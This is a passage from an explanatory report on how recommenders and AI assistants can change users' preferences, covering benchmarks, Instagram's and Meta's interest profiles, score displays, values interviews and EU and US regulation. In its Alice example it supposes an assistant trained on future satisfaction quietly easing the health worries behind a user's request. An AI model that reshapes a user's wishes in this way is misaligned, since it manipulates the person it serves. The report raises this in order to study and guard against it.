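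Conversation logs don't settle the matter either, because they seldom show when or why a preference changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating months of artificial conversation in which a known life event causes each change. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, compared with 20% for guessing, and every model sometimes answered with a preference that the user had since given up. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can follow changes caused by life events. An assistant also needs to recognise changes that it caused, and developers still need randomised tests for that.

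### Aligning assistants to changing norms

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should loosen its hold on users who have fallen behind changing norms, and learn faster about them:

$$\dot\alpha = -\eta\,\alpha\,\lVert V-E\rVert^2 + \kappa\,(\alpha_{\text{target}}-\alpha) \qquad\qquad \lambda = \lambda_{\text{base}} + \eta_\lambda \lVert V-E\rVert^2$$

$V$ stands for the user's values, $E$ for the values best suited to current conditions, and $\dot\alpha$ for how fast the assistant's pull changes. The constants $\eta$, $\kappa$ and $\eta_\lambda$ set how strongly the assistant reacts. As the gap between $V$ and $E$ widens, the pull weakens and learning speeds up, and both return to normal once the user has caught up. In a simulation of a sudden change in norms, weakening the pull alone left the assistant's estimate out of date, so the assistant dragged the user back when the pull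 returned. Speeding up learning as well largely fixed this.

No assistant can observe $E$, so it would have to rely on indirect signals, as Tomašev and colleagues accept. Their model also assumes that norms move in a good direction, though they point out that a society might be abandoning protections for human rights, in which case holding on to old values could help. The system also could not distinguish a user who knowingly rejects the prevailing norms from one who has failed to keep up with them.

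Even so, the model gives a reason to care about a small pull from assistants when nearly everyone has one. In one version, norms also respond to what people value. If norms respond as fast as people adjust to them, they move at half the speed of the outside pressures on them when assistants have no pull, and at a sixth of the pressures' speed when $\alpha$ is 0.4. The researchers call this double stagnation. The result comes from algebra and simulations, with no human data.

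### Choosing by type of system

No published study appears to have tried penalised, path-specific or norm-tracking objectives on real users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there are no real-world benchmarks for how preferences change over the long term. We therefore inferred the guide below from the theory, simulations and experiments on how people change, and nobody has tested it.

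| Type of system | Whose preferences to train on | Safeguard | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off tool, such as a map app | The user's current preferences for the task, with more weight on recent data | Score each task separately | People start to use it daily, or it starts to show them scores |
| Feed | The user's current preferences, checked against those of similar people without the feed | A path-specific score and a long-term holdout group | The gap between users and the holdout group keeps growing |
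| Long-term assistant | The user's current instructions, within limits that the user has set | No training on users' ratings of the whole relationship | Earlier and current wishes conflict |
| Tutor | A learning goal that the student or teacher has openly chosen | Tests that students take without the tutor | The student no longer wants the goal |

One-off tools can use the simplest objective because they have little chance to change anyone's preferences. For feeds, a holdout group gives a better baseline than random recommendations. Scoring one click at a time would reduce the incentive to change users' preferences, but it would also reward clickbait. Developers could offset this by asking some users the next day whether they were glad they had watched what they clicked on.

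Long-term assistants are the hardest case. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Initial reward favours refusing, while real-time reward favours ordering. A reasonable assistant would probably remind her of her first request, then order the food. But if its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might already have eased the health worries that led to that request. ParetoUD is too strict to be the training objective here, but it is a useful warning test. If an earlier Alice would have preferred no assistant at all, the developers should find out why.

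A privileged reward suits a tutor better than a feed, because tutors are supposed to change people. *Reflections and New Directions* contrasts a model that gives users whatever their behaviour seems to show they want with one that aims to help them learn and offers hints. Students in a hurry might well rate the first model higher. The chosen goal should cover what the student learns and leave their other preferences alone. It should also be easy to change, because a student who has come to hate the piano while working towards a piano exam is in much the same position as Derek.

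## Designing the categories, scores and controls that people see

The running app doubled a runner's interest in pace just by displaying an accurate estimate, so its developers need more than a good training objective. They also have to choose which categories to compute, which to display and how precisely, whether users can change them, and when they expire. Few experiments have tested these choices directly, so much of the guidance below is inferred from research on labels and counting.

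### What to compute and what to show

If the app records only pace, training over a long horizon can reward it for making runners care about pace. Recording scenery too would weaken that reward, but measuring more of someone's life has its own drawbacks. In *Measured Enough*, Abdalazim, Zanardi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 academics to imagine software that tracked their work. Participants wanted it to collect data only in working contexts, and one said that free time would not feel relaxing if they had to track it. These are reactions to an imaginary product, but they fit Etkin's finding that people enjoy walking less when they can see a step count. The running app could avoid some of this problem by using scenery to choose routes without showing a scenery score.

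Instagram now shows people many of the interests it infers. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes Your Algorithm, an AI-written summary of the topics that shape a user's recommendations. Users can ask for more or less of a topic or add new ones. The feature began with short videos in December 2025 and covered the whole app in English by June 2026. Some recommended posts now carry a label such as "From Running".

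Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLEAR* how Meta, Instagram's owner, builds the list of interests it shows users. A language model proposes interests from a user's recent activity. The system then searches the user's history for events that support each interest, drops interests with too little support and displays some of the rest. The researchers call this profile "legible" because the user can read it, whereas Scott was concerned with making people readable to an institution. They don't claim that the list reveals everything the recommender has learned.

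With no minimum number of supporting events, 70% of the retained interests matched a reference profile written by a language model and covered 46% of that profile's interests. Requiring three supporting events raised the match to 77% but cut the coverage to 29%. A strict threshold seems right for a display, because a wrong label may persist, while a missing one does little harm.

In one study, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and called about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without being interested, and 29% were passing interests. The accuracy figure may be too high, since users of the personality program KnowMe hesitated to correct descriptions they disagreed with. Meta could check by mixing in topics from strangers' profiles, after warning raters that some entries were random. The 88.5% would be much stronger evidence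 of accuracy if raters accepted 5% of the strangers' topics than if they accepted half.

### Explanations can make labels more convincing

People need to see their profile to correct it. But in experiments by Summers and colleagues, ads changed how people saw themselves only when they believed the ads reflected their own behaviour. Instagram's "From Running" label encourages that belief. Such an explanation may therefore help one user remove a wrong category from their profile but persuade another to accept a category that is only partly accurate.

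Brown wants recommenders to be explainable and controllable, but the wording of the explanation probably matters. "You're into running" describes a person, while "You watched four running videos this week, and we recommended three of them" describes events and shows the system's part in them. Meta's system already links each inferred interest to supporting events, so it has much of the information needed for the second kind of explanation. When Springer and Whittaker showed people the word-by-word evidence behind a mood reading, some began to doubt the reading. This suggests that detailed evidence could make people defer less to such readings, though the experiment didn't measure how they saw themselves.

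Instagram also lets users share their list of interests with friends and followers. In earlier experiments, people who had presented themselves as having a trait came to see themselves that way after feedback confirmed it. Sharing an inferred list combines public self-presentation with confirming feedback from an algorithm, so it could strengthen the label's effect on how users see themselves, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. A platform could randomly offer some users labels alone and others labels with evidence, then hide both versions for a month and compare what the two groups searched for.

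### Four kinds of profile

Most recommenders describe a user with a long list of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers have proposed using a paragraph of ordinary language instead. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives examples of edits users could make, such as deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films. A profile that people can inspect and correct is called scrutable. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies find that recommenders using such profiles are about as accurate as existing ones, and sometimes better.

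Accurate recommendations don't show that the description is true. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which how well people felt a profile represented them was only weakly related to how well it worked for recommendation. A user could approve a flattering profile that produces poor suggestions, or get good suggestions from one they don't recognise.

| Type of profile | What the user can do | How it might change them |
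|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Nothing directly, though there is no label to adopt | Through the items it selects |
| Visible, with fixed labels | Notice mistakes | By presenting a guess as a fact about them |
| Editable | Remove mistakes and request new topics | By supplying wording that they then approve |
| Written by the user | Name things that the system never measured | By fixing a description they might have outgrown |

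No published experiment appears to have assigned people to all four designs and tracked what they later wanted. The visible, fixed profile looks like the worst choice, because people may adopt its labels and cannot correct them. Editing lets people fix mistakes, but it may also make them more attached to the labels they keep, since keeping a label is a kind of choice and people tend to value an option more after choosing it.

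Profiles that users write in their own words should impose the fewest outside categories, provided the system can act on those words. Meta's system converts what people type into a standardised interest before storing it, so "slow runs with my sister" could end up as something close to "running". Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, a wish that doesn't fit this format.

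### What happens after an edit

An edit is useful only if it changes what the recommender shows. Guo and colleagues report that when Instagram users added interests, on average 79.6% of those interests produced a matching video the same day. In a randomised test, switching off the components that act on requests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. Requests for less of a topic are harder to carry out. Suppressed topics still reappeared, although an additional filter reduced this by 24% over 28 days.

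People liked 11.55% of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they watched the requested videos for 10% less time and skipped slightly more of them within three seconds. Perhaps people request what they wish they enjoyed, or press "like" to teach the system, as some of Cen and colleagues' participants did. The requested videos may also have been worse. Whatever the reason, a feed trained on watch time would tend to drift away from what users had asked for.

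Guo and colleagues don't report how many people edit their list. Social Media Today (2026) predicted that people won't use the controls, but gave no data. Testimony about another optional feature gives that prediction some support. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports a data scientist's testimony that only 0.165% of teenagers turned on a prompt to take a break from Instagram. That prompt was a different kind of control, but a company should find out how many users edit their lists before relying on editing to protect them.

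Easier access to the controls may help. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes prototypes that open the topic controls with a swipe. *Compass* (2026) reports that asking people to reflect while they browse can bring a feed closer to what they want after reflection. Frequent questions could also shape the answers, so a test of such a system needs a comparison group that is never asked.

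### When labels should expire

Meta lets inferred interests expire as the evidence for them fades, but keeps users' own edits until the users change them. This prevents the system from undoing a correction without the user noticing, but it also preserves topics that users added during a brief enthusiasm and may no longer care about.

When a system infers a label for a user, its recommendations can produce the evidence that keeps the label in place. Suppose a system keeps the label "running" for anyone who watches three running videos a month, and shows ten such videos a month to everyone with the label. A user who watches 30% of whatever appears will watch three on average, and will often keep the label without any special interest in running. Developers could prevent this by counting only evidence that the system did not prompt, such as searches. They could also stop recommending a topic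 for a few weeks and see whether the user looks for it.

Nobody seems to have tested how long labels should last. A reasonable starting point would be to let inferred labels lapse within months unless new, unprompted evidence supports them, and to ask users once a year whether their own edits still hold. But a request to avoid a topic, such as diet videos, should stay in force without the user having to repeat it.

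### Scores, ranges and aims

Etkin's results suggest hiding the score by default for activities people do mainly for pleasure, with an option to turn it on for training. People may not choose the display that changes their behaviour most. Abdalazim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software improved office workers' performance only when it reported their distraction rather than their productivity.

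If an app does show a score, it can show a range. This is more honest about uncertainty, but wide bands have a side effect. Suppose the running app rounds its estimate of a runner's weight on pace to the nearest 0.5, and runners respond to the rounded number as they did to the exact one:

$$w_{\text{next}} = \text{baseline} + 0.5 \times \text{rounded estimate}$$

A runner with a baseline of 0.4 sees 0.5, moves to 0.65, sees 0.5 again and stays there. With an exact score they would have reached 0.8, so rounding stops the loop early. But a runner with a baseline of 0.49 settles at 0.74, while one with a baseline of 0.52 moves to 0.77, which is displayed as 1.0, and settles at 1.02. These two runners started 0.03 apart and ended 0.28 apart because of where the developers set the boundary between bands. Named categories such as "casual" and "serious" could have the same effect. No experiment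 appears to have compared how exact scores and ranges affect what people want.

Another option is to ask people about their aims before showing them any metric. A runner who writes "time outdoors with my sister" before seeing a pace score can later compare the score with that aim. This could help people keep making the check that separates a useful proxy from value capture, although writing down an aim may also make it harder to abandon. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026) describes a feature that uses the opposite order, inviting users to highlight three topics for the coming year alongside a list that Meta's AI has already chosen. A company could test whether the order matters by asking a random group of users for their topics before showing them the list.

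Like counts are scores too, and Meta will soon hide them from teenagers in the US. It agreed to do so in an August 2026 settlement with US states, which had accused it of designing features that led children to use its apps compulsively. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a ban on showing like counts to users under 18, but the privacy group EPIC describes hidden counts as a default, which may be a weaker requirement.

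Meta tried hiding likes in a January 2020 experiment, after research linked getting fewer likes with worse mental health in some teenagers. According to Platformer, the company has long called the results inconclusive, and the states alleged that it expected hidden counts to cut advertising revenue by 1%. A company's summary of its own test is weak evidence when the company has money at stake. Mental health is also a different outcome from value capture, which researchers could study by checking whether teenagers post different things once nobody can see the count.

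The age limit offers a natural comparison between people just under 18 and those just over. But the settlement also gives under-18s a default limit of two hours a day and blocks overnight use, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of these changes. A cleaner test would randomise only the like count, among adults.

### Asking people about their values

All these controls still describe people by topics and scores. Edelman (2021) proposes recording what people try to pay attention to, because their choices can misrepresent what they value. For example, someone who buys a car because there is no public transport appears to prefer cars. Friends who would love to play tennis together appear to prefer playing apart if the booking system offers only individual sessions.

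Edelman uses the term "attentional policy" for a habit of looking for something in a particular situation, such as kind words when giving feedback or each breath while doing chores. People follow some policies because of a specific chain of consequences, such as speaking carefully to avoid angering the boss and losing their job. Other policies have many benefits that people don't list or monitor, and people would keep these policies even if any one benefit turned out not to be real. Edelman counts this second kind as sources of meaning, and suggests judging products by whether they leave room for them. In Marta's case, the app would ask what she looks for on a good run, and she might mention her sister and the trees.

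Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later developed the idea in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviewed 500 Americans about what mattered in difficult situations, such as advising someone considering an abortion. It also helped turn their answers into short descriptions called values cards. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% felt the process represented them well.

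That is encouraging, but people may also accept a well-written card because it sounds better than what they said. The card is itself a label, and it draws on the person's own history and is usually flattering, the same features that made labels persuasive in the advertising experiments. Researchers could test this by asking participants to describe the same value in their own words a month later, and comparing those who had seen a card with those who had only been interviewed.

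Scoring these values would create a further problem. By Edelman's account, people who live by such a value don't monitor whether it benefits them each time. If the app showed Marta that she had been "fully present" on four runs this week, she would have something to monitor, and she might again start running to raise a number. It is probably safer for developers to ask users about such values occasionally, and learn from the answers, than to display the values on a dashboard.

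### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders on online platforms, which are services that store users' posts and show them to the public. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters behind recommendations, why those parameters matter and how users can change them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that is not based on profiling.

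Neither article requires a platform to show people their inferred profile or let them edit it. General data protection law gives people rights to see and correct their personal data, but these are easier to apply to a wrong date of birth than to a doubtful inference that someone loves running. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people meaningful information about why they are seeing a particular ad. This improves transparency, but the same kind of information changed how people saw themselves in the advertising experiments.

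The US has no general equivalent of Article 38, but the Meta settlement creates something similar for teenagers. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a feed that shows only posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. American adults don't get this option, as the title of *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) indicates. Teenagers can return to the recommended feed, parents can set the default, and Meta says it will periodically remind teenagers about the option.

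Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests a limit to all such options. People kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced, so a feed without profiling can still reflect earlier profiling. A platform could mark which accounts a user found through recommendations and offer to remove them, but the rules don't require this.

The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta will still earn nearly all its money from advertising, and so from attention. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta denies liability and that the settlement sets no standard for states that did not join it.

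Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to regulating changes in people themselves. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, whether or not the company intended the distortion. This ban applies only if the distortion leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans harmful distortion that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

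Marta's pace score would almost certainly be legal. The app displays it openly, it is accurate, and a new love of racing is hardly a significant harm. The article is also about decisions, but an app can change what someone wants over a year without any single decision for a court to examine. Even in a more serious case, a regulator would have to show what the person would have done without the system, which is very hard unless the company has kept a holdout group.

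The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks from their recommenders, including serious harm to mental well-being, but not to measure whether users' preferences have changed. Smaller services don't have to assess these risks. A running app that suggests routes and publishes nothing from its users probably falls outside Articles 27 and 38, so its developers could show beginners a pace score every day without explaining how the app chooses their routes.
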